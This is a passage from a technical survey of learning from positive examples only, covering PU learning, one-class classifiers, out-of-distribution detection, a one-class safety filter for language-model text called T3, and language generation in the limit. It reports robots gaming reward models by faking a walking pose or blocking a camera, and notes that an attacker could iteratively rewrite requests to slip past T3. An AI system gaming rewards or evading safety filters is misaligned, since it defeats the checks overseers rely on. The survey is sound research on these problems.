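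The rule from 2002 leads to the same choice, because both candidates contain all the good examples and the wrong one accepts less of the pool. Lee and colleagues solve this with a "pessimistic" procedure that applies the rule repeatedly. After each round, the learner discards the pool cases that its latest choice rejects. In this example, the first round discards the parcels. Of the 600 objects left, "at least 300 grams" accepts 300 and "at most 500 grams" accepts all 600, so the second round picks the true rule. The final classifier accepts only what the choices from every round accept, which here is 300 to 500 grams. That range is right for everything the kitchen makes.

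This range is not one of the candidates, and none of the candidates would work. The learner would have had the same data if the true rule were "at most 500 grams", the parcels were real products and the underweight burritos were the strays. The range is right in both situations, while each single limit is wrong in at least one of them.

The procedure provably limits false acceptances. It runs for 1/(σε)^q rounds. In the kitchen example σ is 0.6, so an error ε of 5% takes 34 rounds.

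1. Each round discards different cases, and never more than the round before. The last round therefore discards at most 1/34 of the pool, or about 3%.
2. The true rule was among the options in that round, and it would have discarded no more than the chosen rule did. So the bad cases that remain make up at most about 3% of the pool.
3. By the condition on the pool, those cases make up at most 3%/0.6 = 5% of the cases in use.

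Sampling error adds a little to these figures. Finding the best candidate in each round can also take a very long time. For a wide range of classes, Lee and colleagues give a version that is efficient when there are many measurements, but its running time typically grows exponentially with 1/ε.

A strong assumption about the natural distribution can replace the pool of unlabelled data. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2024), in *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians*, assume that all cases, good and bad, follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. If the true concept is everything on one side of a flat boundary, the good examples look like a bell curve with a piece cut off. Their algorithm can find the boundary from good examples alone, in time polynomial in the number of measurements, but only because the learner knows what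 shape the missing piece must have.

### How the methods perform

*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods on four datasets and found that none was best overall. It also found two common mistakes in how researchers had tested such methods.

Researchers often take a mixed collection, label some of its good cases and use the rest as the unlabelled pool. If 30% of the collection is good and they label half of those cases, only about 18% of the pool is good, but many methods still assume 30%. Labelling more good cases widens this gap, and the accuracy of these methods fell as the number of labels rose. Putting the labelled cases back into the pool when computing u corrects the mismatch.

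The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, for two ways of dividing its ten classes into good and bad. In each pair, the first figure is the accuracy without the remedy and the second is the accuracy with it.

| Method | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimator (uPU) | 80.2% → 85.9% | 66.2% → 77.2% |
| Non-negative estimator (nnPU) | 82.0% → 85.5% | 74.3% → 77.7% |
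| Dist-PU, from 2022 | 81.6% → 87.1% | 73.5% → 72.6% |

Once the pool is repaired, the oldest of the three methods does almost as well as the newest on the first division and better on the second. Some of the field's apparent progress may therefore have come from how researchers ran the tests.

The other mistake was to choose a method's settings using labelled bad cases, which a real user wouldn't have. Wang and colleagues instead used the risk formula, which estimates accuracy from good and unlabelled cases if π is known. Most methods lost only a few points of accuracy, but Holistic-PU fell from 81.8% to 50.2% on the first division, no better than chance.

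No method can separate good cases from bad ones if their measurements hardly differ. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest possible error for a pool that is half good and half bad as (1 − t)/2. Here t is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the good and bad distributions assign to the same set of cases. If t is 0.2, even the best possible learner is wrong 40% of the time.

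Gabetni and colleagues wanted to detect photographs that had been corrupted, restyled or generated by AI, using only ordinary photographs as good examples. Their method first labels the pool cases nearest to the good examples and those furthest away, then works inwards from both ends, labelling the neighbours of cases it has already labelled. The results came close to those of fully supervised methods. The method compared the images using features from a large pre-trained network, not raw pixels, which suggests that the choice of measurements matters a great deal.

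### Abstaining when the cases change

Unlabelled cases can also help a learner that has labelled examples of both good and bad cases but must judge unfamiliar ones. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced this problem in 2020 and called it PQ learning. The labelled cases come from a distribution P, and the unlabelled ones come from Q, the distribution on which the classifier will be used. Q can be any distribution, including one chosen by an adversary. The classifier can answer yes, answer no or abstain.

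Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give two requirements for a classifier trained on cases from a distribution P and used on new cases from a distribution Q. With high probability, it must give a wrong answer on at most a share ε of the cases from Q and abstain on at most a share ε of the cases from P. The second requirement limits abstention on P rather than Q because Q may have nothing in common with the training data, and the classifier may then have to abstain on every new case. The share of new cases on which it abstains is at most ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If 20% of new cases come from an unfamiliar source and the rest from P, a classifier with ε = 1% abstains on at most 21% of all new cases.

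The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled cases, then separates the cases the classifier accepts from those it rejects. Within each group, it trains further classifiers to pick out cases that clearly come from Q and not from P, and it abstains on those.

Early PQ learners relied on subroutines that are very slow when there are many measurements, even for flat boundaries. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first methods whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of measurements. These methods assume that the training cases follow a standard distribution, such as a normal one. Another approach tests for a change in distribution and abstains on the whole batch if it finds one, but earlier versions could reject a batch because of a tiny change.

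PQ learning comes closer than the other methods here to handling an optimiser, because Q can be the output of one. If a producer makes the same burrito every time, the classifier is wrong about either all of Q or none of it, so an error limit of 1% rules out a mistake on that burrito. But the learner needs a sample of the products before it chooses a classifier. If the producer then searches for something the finished classifier accepts, Q changes and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also requires realisability and labelled bad examples.

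### Rewards for robots

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) applied positive-unlabelled learning to a system that was actively optimising. They trained simulated robots with reward models, which had learned from scored examples to judge camera images. The robots found ways to get high scores without doing the task. One that was supposed to walk stood still in a walking pose, and another that was supposed to stack blocks obstructed the camera's view of them.

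Xu and Denil added a second classifier to decide where the reward model could be trusted. Its positive examples were the situations on which the reward model had been trained, and its unlabelled examples came from the robot's recent experience. Whenever this classifier rejected a situation, the robot received no reward. This is close to Taylor's idea of a region in which people's judgement is reliable, except that the classifier also learned from unlabelled cases.

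Experiments compared positive-unlabelled learning with treating all of a robot's experience as bad. In the stacking task, both versions improved at first. The second then got worse, because it learned to recognise the particular training examples and withheld reward from good behaviour too. The positive-unlabelled version reached the best possible performance. In an object-lifting task, it did about as well as a robot trained on the true reward. Taking the lowest score from several reward models, a common defence, worked less well.

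The same approach helped with imitation. In a standard method, a classifier learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the robot's, and the robot earns reward when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. As the robot improves, the classifier has to rely on irrelevant differences, such as the lighting. Xu and Denil treated the robot's behaviour as unlabelled, since some of it was successful. Their robot learned to lift almost as well as the expert. It also beat the standard method at stacking, but did not match the expert.

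The assumed share of good cases was again a weak point. The imitation classifier labelled every attempt a failure when this value was too low and a success when it was too high. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting. The true share rises as the robot improves, but the experiments used a fixed value found by trial and error.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, applied the method to robots that learn only from recordings. For each of four tasks with a simulated arm, they had 8,000 recorded attempts. They used between 161 and 298 successful ones as demonstrations and the rest as the unlabelled pool. Their system learned a reward by comparing the demonstrations with the pool, used it to rate all the recordings, and trained robots on the rated recordings. These robots scored 20% to 100% higher than robots that only copied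 the recorded actions. Of the several ways they tried to train the reward model, the positive-unlabelled one did best overall.

The system was also less affected by bad data than a robot that copied everything. In a walking task from another set of simulations, adding poor attempts doubled the number of recordings. The copying robot's score fell by 37%, while the system's score hardly changed.

### Leaving the pool

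In the 2019 experiments, the robot's new experience was added to the unlabelled pool, so when the robot discovered a new trick, the classifier could learn to reject it. But the robot had to perform the trick first, which is acceptable in a simulation but much less so in a nanofactory that could make a new poison. The 2020 system avoided this problem by training the robot to repeat the recorded actions that seemed better than its own, which kept its behaviour close to the recordings.

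The guarantees in this section offer little protection when the pool is fixed and the search is unrestricted, because they limit only the average error over cases that resemble the pool. If the poisonous recipe comes up once in a million meals, a pool of 100 meals will almost certainly not include it, and the learner may reject some harmless recipe instead of the poisonous one. The learner's average error is still tiny, but a cook who searches the whole book for the cheapest recipe may choose the poisonous one.

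For a producer to benefit from Lee and colleagues' guarantee, its own output would have to satisfy their inequality in place of D*. With q = 1, it could make no set of cases more than 1/σ times as likely as the pool does. A producer that makes a one-in-a-million recipe every time satisfies this only if σ is one in a million, which raises the number of examples required by a factor of a trillion.

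## One-class classifiers and the error they control

A learner without a pool of unlabelled cases can still study how the good examples are spread out. A one-class classifier is a rule, fitted to good examples alone, that accepts cases resembling them and rejects the rest. The region it accepts is meant to hold a chosen share of the natural distribution b, such as 95% of good burritos. Unlike the closure, this method does not require a list of candidate concepts that includes the true one.

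Plenty of regions do that. If the weights of good burritos follow a bell curve with a mean of 400 grams and a standard deviation of 50, each of these holds 95% of them:

- from 302 to 498 grams
- everything above 318 grams
- every weight except those between 397 and 403 grams

The second region lets in a burrito weighing a tonne, and the third rejects the most ordinary burritos of all. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that the number of such regions is infinite, so a learner needs some way to choose. The usual choice is the smallest, which statisticians call the minimum-volume set:

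minimise volume(C), subject to b(C) ≥ α,

where C is the region and α is the chosen share. Here it is the first region on the list.

The minimum-volume set contains the places where the density of good cases (their probability per unit of volume) is above some threshold. If a region left out a dense place and included a sparse one, swapping them could keep the same probability in less volume. Like Turner's volume penalty, choosing the minimum-volume set makes sense if bad cases are spread evenly over the whole space.

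### Support vector methods

Estimating a density is difficult when there are many measurements, so Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, look for the boundary directly. Their method, the one-class support vector machine, compares cases using a kernel, a function that measures similarity. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2s²),

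which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The width s controls how fast it falls. The classifier accepts a new case x if its weighted similarity to the n training examples is high enough:

γ₁k(x₁, x) + … + γₙk(xₙ, x) ≥ ρ.

Training chooses the threshold ρ and the weights γ, which add up to 1. No weight may exceed 1/(νn), where ν is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks. Examples well inside the boundary get a weight of zero, and examples outside it get the maximum. The meaning of ν follows from this:

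1. Every training example outside the boundary has weight 1/(νn). The weights add up to 1, so at most νn examples can be outside.
2. Since no weight is larger than 1/(νn), at least νn examples must have some weight. These are the support vectors.

With 1,000 burritos and ν = 0.05, at most 50 training burritos fall outside the boundary and at least 50 are support vectors. According to *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015), both shares approach ν as the number of examples grows, so we can estimate the minimum-volume set by setting ν to 1 − α. A small ν tends to make the classifier faster to use, because it compares each new case only with the support vectors, and there are fewer of them.

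The parameter ν limits how many good training cases the classifier rejects, but the width s largely determines what else it accepts. When s is very small, the classifier accepts a tiny separate region around each training burrito, and when s is very large, these regions merge into one that may include a lot of empty space. Both classifiers stay within the limit set by ν, and we can't tell from the good examples alone which one accepts more poison.

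Tax and Duin (1999) put the smallest possible sphere around the examples, a method now known as support vector data description (SVDD). With centre a and radius R, it solves

minimise R² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ), subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Each ξᵢ measures how far example i lies outside the sphere, and C sets the penalty for leaving examples out. A low C gives a smaller sphere that excludes more of them. Kernels allow more flexible shapes, and with the kernel above and C = 1/(νn), the method gives the same boundary as the one-class support vector machine.

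Tax and Duin mention as an advantage that one can immediately estimate the share of good cases the description will reject. Estimating how many bad cases it will accept would require some examples of bad cases.

### When a network picks the features

Deep SVDD, which Lukas Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the fixed kernel with a neural network φ. The network turns each case into a short list of numbers, and training pulls the good examples towards a fixed point c by minimising

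(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + a penalty on large network weights.

The classifier accepts a new case if φ places it within some radius of c.

This can produce a classifier that accepts everything, a failure researchers call collapse. For example, suppose the training data is three good burritos weighing 300, 400 and 500 grams, c = 1, and the network only multiplies the weight, in hundreds of grams, by some number w. Ignoring the small penalty, the best w is 0.24, which gives outputs of 0.72, 0.96 and 1.2. A radius of 0.28 then accepts anything from 300 to 533 grams. But if the network may also add a constant, it can set w to 0 and the constant to 1. The output is then exactly c for every object, so the training error is zero and the classifier accepts everything. Bad examples would raise the training error of such a classifier, but good examples alone do not.

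Ruff and colleagues prevent it by removing the added constants from the network, fixing c away from zero before training, and avoiding units that level off at a nonzero value, since these can imitate a constant. Milder versions of the problem can remain. If every training burrito has exactly one tortilla, the network can use the tortilla count as its missing constant and ignore the burrito's weight.

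Toxin is a more worrying case, because the trained classifier does not use the toxin level if no training burrito contains any toxin. The network's weight on that level then has no effect on the training error, so the penalty on large weights shrinks it to zero. A bounding box drawn around the same burritos would reject even a trace of toxin. Yudkowsky's hope that wholesome examples will exclude poison therefore depends heavily on the method, even when the learner measures the poison directly.

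### What a threshold certifies

All these methods score how strange each case is. Conformal prediction turns that score into a decision with a known error rate by setting aside some good examples before training and comparing new cases with them.

Suppose the kitchen holds out 999 good burritos. It rejects a new burrito if at most 9 of the 999 have scores at least as extreme. If the new burrito is good, and comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The kitchen rejects it only if it is among the 10 most extreme, and the chance of that is 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower the figure. In general, with n held-out examples, one computes

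p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

and rejects the case if p is at most the false rejection rate one is willing to allow. With only 99 held-out burritos, a 1% rule would reject a new burrito only if it was stranger than all of them.

The argument requires the new good case to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 burritos is equally likely. This holds if the burritos are drawn independently from one unchanging source. If the kitchen switches to a new supplier, its burritos may still be good, but the 1% no longer applies. The 1% is also an average over possible held-out sets. For a single set of 999, the true rate of false rejection will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

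The proof holds for any score, including a useless one. A classifier that gives every burrito a random number still falsely rejects only 1% of good ones, but it accepts 99% of poisoned ones. A better score may catch more poisoned burritos, but the threshold doesn't guarantee it. If a poisoned burrito has the same measurements as a good one that passes, it gets the same score and passes too.

The closure controls the opposite error, which is accepting bad cases. If the true concept is among its candidates, it never accepts one, though it may reject nearly all the good cases. A one-class classifier with a held-out threshold rejects few good cases but may accept any number of bad ones, which is the error Valiant and Taylor mostly wanted to prevent.

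### The smallest region depends on the measurements

The minimum-volume set depends on the scale used to measure the data. Suppose that half of all good burritos contain less than a gram of chilli, and that the natural logarithm of the amount in grams follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In grams, the smallest region that holds 95% of good burritos runs from 0.03 to 5.2. On the log scale, the smallest region corresponds to 0.14 to 7.1 grams. A burrito with 6 grams of chilli is therefore an outlier on the first scale and normal on the second, although both scales carry the same information.

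Le Lan and Dinh give the general rule. If an invertible function f converts one set of measurements x into another, the density changes to

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |∂f/∂x|,

where |∂f/∂x| is the factor by which f stretches the space around x. Density rises wherever the conversion squeezes cases together and falls wherever it spreads them out.

The conversion can even remove every difference in density. If the learner replaces each burrito's weight with its percentile among good burritos, the good burritos are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the density is the same everywhere. A 600-gram burrito, at about the 99.997th percentile, then looks no stranger than one at the 50th. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, a similar conversion exists for any number of measurements, and that other conversions can reverse the ranking so that the rarest cases look the most normal. This happens even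 when the learner knows b perfectly, so a shortage of data is not the cause.

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data, how a method classifies a case should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions it uses. Ordinary classification meets this standard, since a rule about weight in grams can be rewritten as a rule about the logarithm of that weight, but density-based methods do not. Dismissing the burrito units as too contrived for anyone to use relies on knowing which descriptions are sensible, and they advise stating such knowledge openly. The held-out threshold still rejects 1% of good burritos in any units, but the units affect which 1% it rejects and which bad burritos it accepts.

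### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a network trained to estimate the density of ordinary images would give strange images a low density, as many researchers expected at the time. It used Glow, a type of network that computes densities exactly. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

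| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

Each CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so the gap of about 1.08 bits per value adds up to roughly 3,300 bits. The density of a typical house-number image was therefore about 2^3,300 times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph. A classifier that accepted high-density images would have accepted the house numbers.

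Two other kinds of network behaved the same way, and so did Glow when the researchers trained it on faces. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. The effect did not work in reverse, because a network trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect in a simplified version of Glow partly to the variance of the images.

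### The likeliest burrito

When there are many measurements, a high-density point can be atypical. If a burrito has 1,000 independent traits, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the densest point is the centre, a burrito that is exactly average in every trait. But a real burrito is a little off in nearly all of them, and the deviations add up, so its distance from the centre is close to √1,000, or about 31.6. Most burritos are between 30 and 33 from the centre, and fewer than one in 10²⁰ is within 25.

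The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times as high as at a typical burrito, but there is so little space near the centre that almost no burritos are found there. The minimum-volume set containing 99% of good burritos is a solid ball with a radius of about 33.3. It includes the centre, and leaving out the nearly empty middle would save almost no volume. This doesn't matter to an inspector, who almost never sees a burrito from the middle, but a producer told to make the burrito with the highest density would make the one at the centre.

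In the discussion under *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a reader suggested making burritos that have low information content relative to known good recipes. Information content is the negative logarithm of probability, so the suggestion amounts to making the most probable burritos. Taylor replied that under almost any distribution, these would be "small, cold, crystalline ones". A frozen crystal has far fewer possible arrangements than a warm burrito, so each arrangement of the crystal can be more probable than any particular arrangement of the warm burrito.

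A typicality test, which Eric Nalisnick and other researchers proposed in 2019, rejects cases that are too likely as well as cases that are not likely enough. For a single case x, it requires

|log p(x) + H| ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy of the good distribution, equal to the average of −log p over good cases, and ε is a tolerance. In the example with 1,000 traits, the test accepts only a thin shell about 31.6 from the centre. It rejects the perfectly average burrito and could also reject many of the house numbers.

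The shell also contains very strange burritos, though. One that is exactly average in 999 traits and 31.6 standard deviations too high in the last has the same density as a typical burrito. It passes because its total deviation is normal and the test doesn't measure how that deviation is divided among the traits. If the last trait is toxin, the burrito could kill someone. Le Lan and Dinh's percentile trick also defeats typicality tests, because it converts the traits to units in which every case has exactly the expected density.

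### When unfamiliar cases can be detected

Recognising that a case comes from a different source than the training data is known as out-of-distribution detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when any method can learn to do it from familiar cases alone. They prove a necessary condition. Let α now be the share of unfamiliar cases that the detector will meet. Then the candidate rules must satisfy

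lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar cases + α × lowest error on unfamiliar cases.

In other words, there must be no trade-off between the two kinds of case. The condition is also sufficient if only one combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is possible.

It fails when the two classes overlap. Suppose the good burritos are spread evenly from 300 to 500 grams and the bad ones from 450 to 600, with equal numbers of each. Accepting everything makes no errors on the good ones, and rejecting everything makes none on the bad ones, so the right-hand side is zero. But both kinds occur between 450 and 500 grams, and the best a rule based on weight can do is reject everything in that range, which gives a total error of 12.5%.

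*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be unlearnable even when good and bad cases never overlap. Allowing the number of examples required to depend on the distribution makes detection learnable in some situations but not in others, and it means that nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough.

Ben-David and colleagues note that with a single familiar class, this is the same task as learning from positive examples, so the cookbook with one poisonous recipe presents the same difficulty. They take the results of Fang and colleagues to mean that no method always succeeds, however much data it gets, unless the true concept or the distributions are restricted in some way.

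### Whether detectors answer the right question

Many practical detectors reuse a network trained to sort familiar cases into classes. They flag an image if the network's classification is uncertain, or if the image's features (the numbers the network computes internally) are far from those of the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither test determines whether the image came from a different source than the training images. A photograph that could be labelled either "desk" or "laptop" makes the classification uncertain even when it comes from the same source. Training a network to tell cats from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so a dog's features may be close to those of the training cats.

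A distance-based detector using a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This measure is called AUROC. In tests of 14 networks trained on a large photo collection, uncertainty-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, over 60% of unfamiliar ones.

Choosing better features would help a lot, but it requires knowledge of the unfamiliar cases. When Li and colleagues restricted the detector to the features that best distinguished a particular set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The features that worked best for one set made the detector worse on others. Larger networks trained on more data did better, but even the largest network's features lacked the information needed to separate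 the hardest images completely.

They make a related objection to density. By Bayes' rule, the evidence that a case is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar),

and the good examples reveal only the denominator. Unlike a density, the ratio doesn't change when the units do. Suppose good burritos weigh 400 grams on average, bad ones weigh 500, and both have a standard deviation of 50. A perfect model of the good burritos finds a 300-gram burrito just as suspicious as a 500-gram one, although bad burritos are hardly ever so light. It has an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below any real burrito, treats heavier as stranger and gets 0.92. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with real images: as they made one density model fit the familiar images less well, its detection steadily improved.

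This criticism is valid, but it doesn't justify modeling good burritos badly. The wrong model did better only because the bad burritos happened to be heavy, and it would have done worse than guessing if they had been light.

The question that Li and colleagues want detectors to answer also differs slightly from Taylor's. Taylor's classifier has to decide whether people's judgement about the old examples carries over to a new case. A burrito from a robot kitchen comes from a new distribution but may still be good. Li and colleagues also prefer that a system cope with harmless changes, such as images from a different hospital, rather than flag them. Taylor's classifier therefore has to know which differences matter, and neither the density nor the source of a case is enough to determine that.

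### Trust the Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues took a more optimistic view in *Trust the Typical* (February 2026). They built T3, a one-class filter for text sent to or written by language models. They argue that a filter should learn what safe text looks like, because nobody can list every kind of harmful text in advance. Taylor gives a similar reason for using only good examples.

T3 starts with about 40,000 safe texts. Three networks called encoders each turn every text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. For each encoder, T3 computes four measures that compare a new text's position with those of its neighbours. Two record whether, and how often, the new text is as close to a safe text as that safe text's own neighbours are. The other two show whether any safe training texts are as close to the new text as its nearest neighbours among all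 the texts under test. A one-class support vector machine or a similar model, fitted to the twelve measures for safe texts, then scores the new text.

The table compares the support vector version with the best other system in each test. Perspective API is a commercial moderation service, while PolyGuard and LlamaGuard are models built to recognise harmful text. Ganguly and colleagues call the figures the false positive rate at 95% detection.

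| Test | T3 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson (hate speech in tweets) | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 36.0% (LlamaGuard) |
| XSTest (requests) | 87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

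The paper's introduction contrasts T3's 2.0% on OffensEval with 75.2% for "the best baseline", but the 75.2% is DuoGuard's score, and Perspective API, PolyGuard and one version of LlamaGuard all did better. T3's lead on OffensEval is still large, but another system beats it in half of these tests.

It is also unclear which error the figures measure. Ganguly and colleagues define them as the share of safe texts flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones. Somebody with only safe texts couldn't set that threshold. But for a further test with 250 safe texts and 46 harmful ones, they report a rate of 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. The rate looks like the share of harmful texts that T3 let in when it accepted 95% of the safe ones. That would be more useful for a cautious system, though it applies only to the harmful texts in that test.

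A bigger problem is that the safe and harmful texts came from different sources. The safe ones were mostly instructions and questions written for AI assistants, while the harmful ones in the first two rows were tweets. A detector that had learned only to tell tweets from instructions would do very well. Inoffensive tweets would have been a good check, because a filter that recognises harm should accept them. The excellent results on harmful texts about computer code and in many languages have the same weakness.

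T3 did no better than chance when both kinds of text came from the same source, hh-rlhf, and the other systems also failed. This source is a collection of paired answers in which people preferred one answer to the other. Ganguly and colleagues reasonably attribute the failure to the data, since even the preferred answers include lists of profanities and the two answers in a pair can differ by a single word. But the appendix also lists hh-rlhf as a source of safe training texts for the main tests, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that T3 saw nothing harmful in training.

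The test for over-refusal distinguishes better between the two explanations because its harmless and toxic prompts both come from OR-Bench. The harmless prompts sound dangerous, so language models often refuse them, and the test adds 600 toxic ones. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.934, slightly ahead of DuoGuard's 0.931, so it can do more than tell one benchmark from another. Its error rate was 25.2%, or 22.2% for the version without a support vector machine, while LlamaGuard's was lower, at 14.8%.

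For this test, T3 trained on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts. The result shows that the method can learn to accept borderline prompts when it has thousands of examples, which is how positive-only learning is supposed to work. It doesn't show how many such prompts the general version, trained on ordinary instructions, would refuse. The published rates may not even measure refusals of harmless prompts, because they correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of the 600 toxic ones in the test but not out of the 1,500 harmless ones.

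T3's success also depends on the other texts being tested. The error rate rose from about 1–2% to between 20% and 35% when T3 used only the two measures that don't use the other test texts. The other two measures work when many harmful texts arrive together, because they are then one another's nearest neighbours. If a single harmful text arrives among safe ones, its distances to the safe training texts and to the safe test texts follow the same distribution, so those two measures look the same as they would for a safe text.

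The choice of encoder matters at least as much. Switching to a larger encoder, with 8 billion parameters, raised T3's error on OffensEval from 2.0% to 39.8%. Ganguly and colleagues emphasise that T3 still beat the older one-class methods, which had error rates above 90%. But the filter did worse with an encoder that is better for general purposes, much as one would expect from Le Lan and Dinh's argument.

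The 46 harmful texts mentioned earlier were a harder test because they disguise dangerous requests as a student's questions. T3 still caught nearly all of them, but they were written to fool language models, not T3. An attacker who could see the score for each draft could keep rewriting a request until it looked typical. T3's results on fixed collections of text don't show how long that would take.

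## Producing good cases compared with checking them

A filter such as T3 checks text that comes from somewhere else. The alternative is a system that writes only good text. In the part of learning theory called learning in the limit, producing good text is easier than checking it, even though the writer also seems to need to know what is good. With good examples alone, a learner can always produce good cases eventually, but it often can't check a producer.

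A learner and an adversary play a game in which both know a list of candidate sets. The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning that the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the true set and shows the learner its members one at a time, in any order, but must eventually show them all. Nobody tells the learner whether its answers are right. The learner succeeds if all its answers are right from some finite step on. Ben-David and colleagues note that the number of examples this takes may depend on the true set and on the order of the examples.

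### Naming the set

In Gold's 1967 model, the learner had to identify the true set. According to *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026), Gold was motivated by the claim, now disputed, that infants learn grammar from correct sentences alone. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) summarises his main negative result, which is that no learner can succeed if the candidates include every finite set and at least one infinite set.

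A simpler collection shows how an adversary can win. Suppose the true set is either all the natural numbers or all of them except one, which could be any number. The adversary shows 2, 3, 4 and so on, but holds back 1. The learner must eventually answer "all except 1", because that may be the true set. When it does, the adversary shows 1 and holds back the next number it hasn't shown. If this repeats forever, every number appears, so the true set is all the natural numbers and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. If at some point the learner never answers that the held-back number is missing, the adversary never shows that number, so the true set leaves it out and the learner's answers stay wrong.

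In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections are learnable. Each candidate L needs a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that no smaller candidate inside L fully contains. After seeing the tell-tale, the learner can safely guess L. If the guess is wrong, the true set must have a member outside L, and the adversary will have to show it.

In the number example, "all the numbers" has no tell-tale, because any finite group leaves out some number i, and "all except i" is a smaller candidate that contains the group. If each candidate instead consists of the multiples of some number, then 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because every candidate that contains 6 also contains all its multiples. The learner can output the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen.

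### Producing without knowing the set

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, gave the learner a different task. It no longer has to name the set, only a member that the adversary hasn't shown yet. They proved that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite sets. (With a finite set, the learner would run out of new members.)

In the number example, the producer can always name a number larger than any it has seen. If 5 is the missing number, every answer is right once a number above 5 has appeared. The producer never determines whether a number is missing or which one it is.

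A producer that stayed inside the closure would never produce a new number here, because any unseen number could be the missing one and so the closure contains only the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's producer therefore has to risk an error at every step, and the theorem guarantees only that the number of errors is finite. Naming ever larger numbers is also the opposite of following a conservative concept, because it moves as far from the examples as it can. It works here because every candidate contains all the numbers beyond some point.

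The general method needs more care. An obvious idea is to trust the first candidate on the list that fits the examples. But if "all the numbers" comes first, no example will ever rule it out, and a producer that always names the smallest unseen number will get stuck on 5. Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead call a candidate critical if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits them. At step t, the producer considers the first t candidates, takes the last critical one and names an unseen member of it. The proof has three steps:

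1. Some of the candidates listed before the true set lack one of its members. Each of these drops out when the adversary shows that member. There are only finitely many, so eventually they are all gone.
2. The earlier candidates that remain all contain the true set, so the true set is critical from then on.
3. Every critical candidate lies inside the critical ones before it. The last one is therefore the true set or a part of it, and all its members are good.

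If the list of candidates is finite, we can say in advance how many examples will be enough. For instance, if we know that the missing number is at most 1,000, the producer can start with 1,001 before it has seen any examples.

Producing burritos seemed more dangerous than inspecting them because the producer was searching for the cheapest one. The producer in this theorem isn't optimising anything, so it can choose whichever cases are easiest to get right. If it had to name the smallest good number not yet shown, as a cost-cutting producer might, it would fail in the number example. The adversary would hold back 1 until the producer named a larger number, then show 1, which would make the producer's answer wrong because 1 was good and smaller. It would then keep doing the same with other numbers.

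### Checking a producer

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied the checker's task. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model, so the true set contains all the correct statements. The checker sees examples from this set and may ask whether the model could output a given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model can output anything outside the true set.

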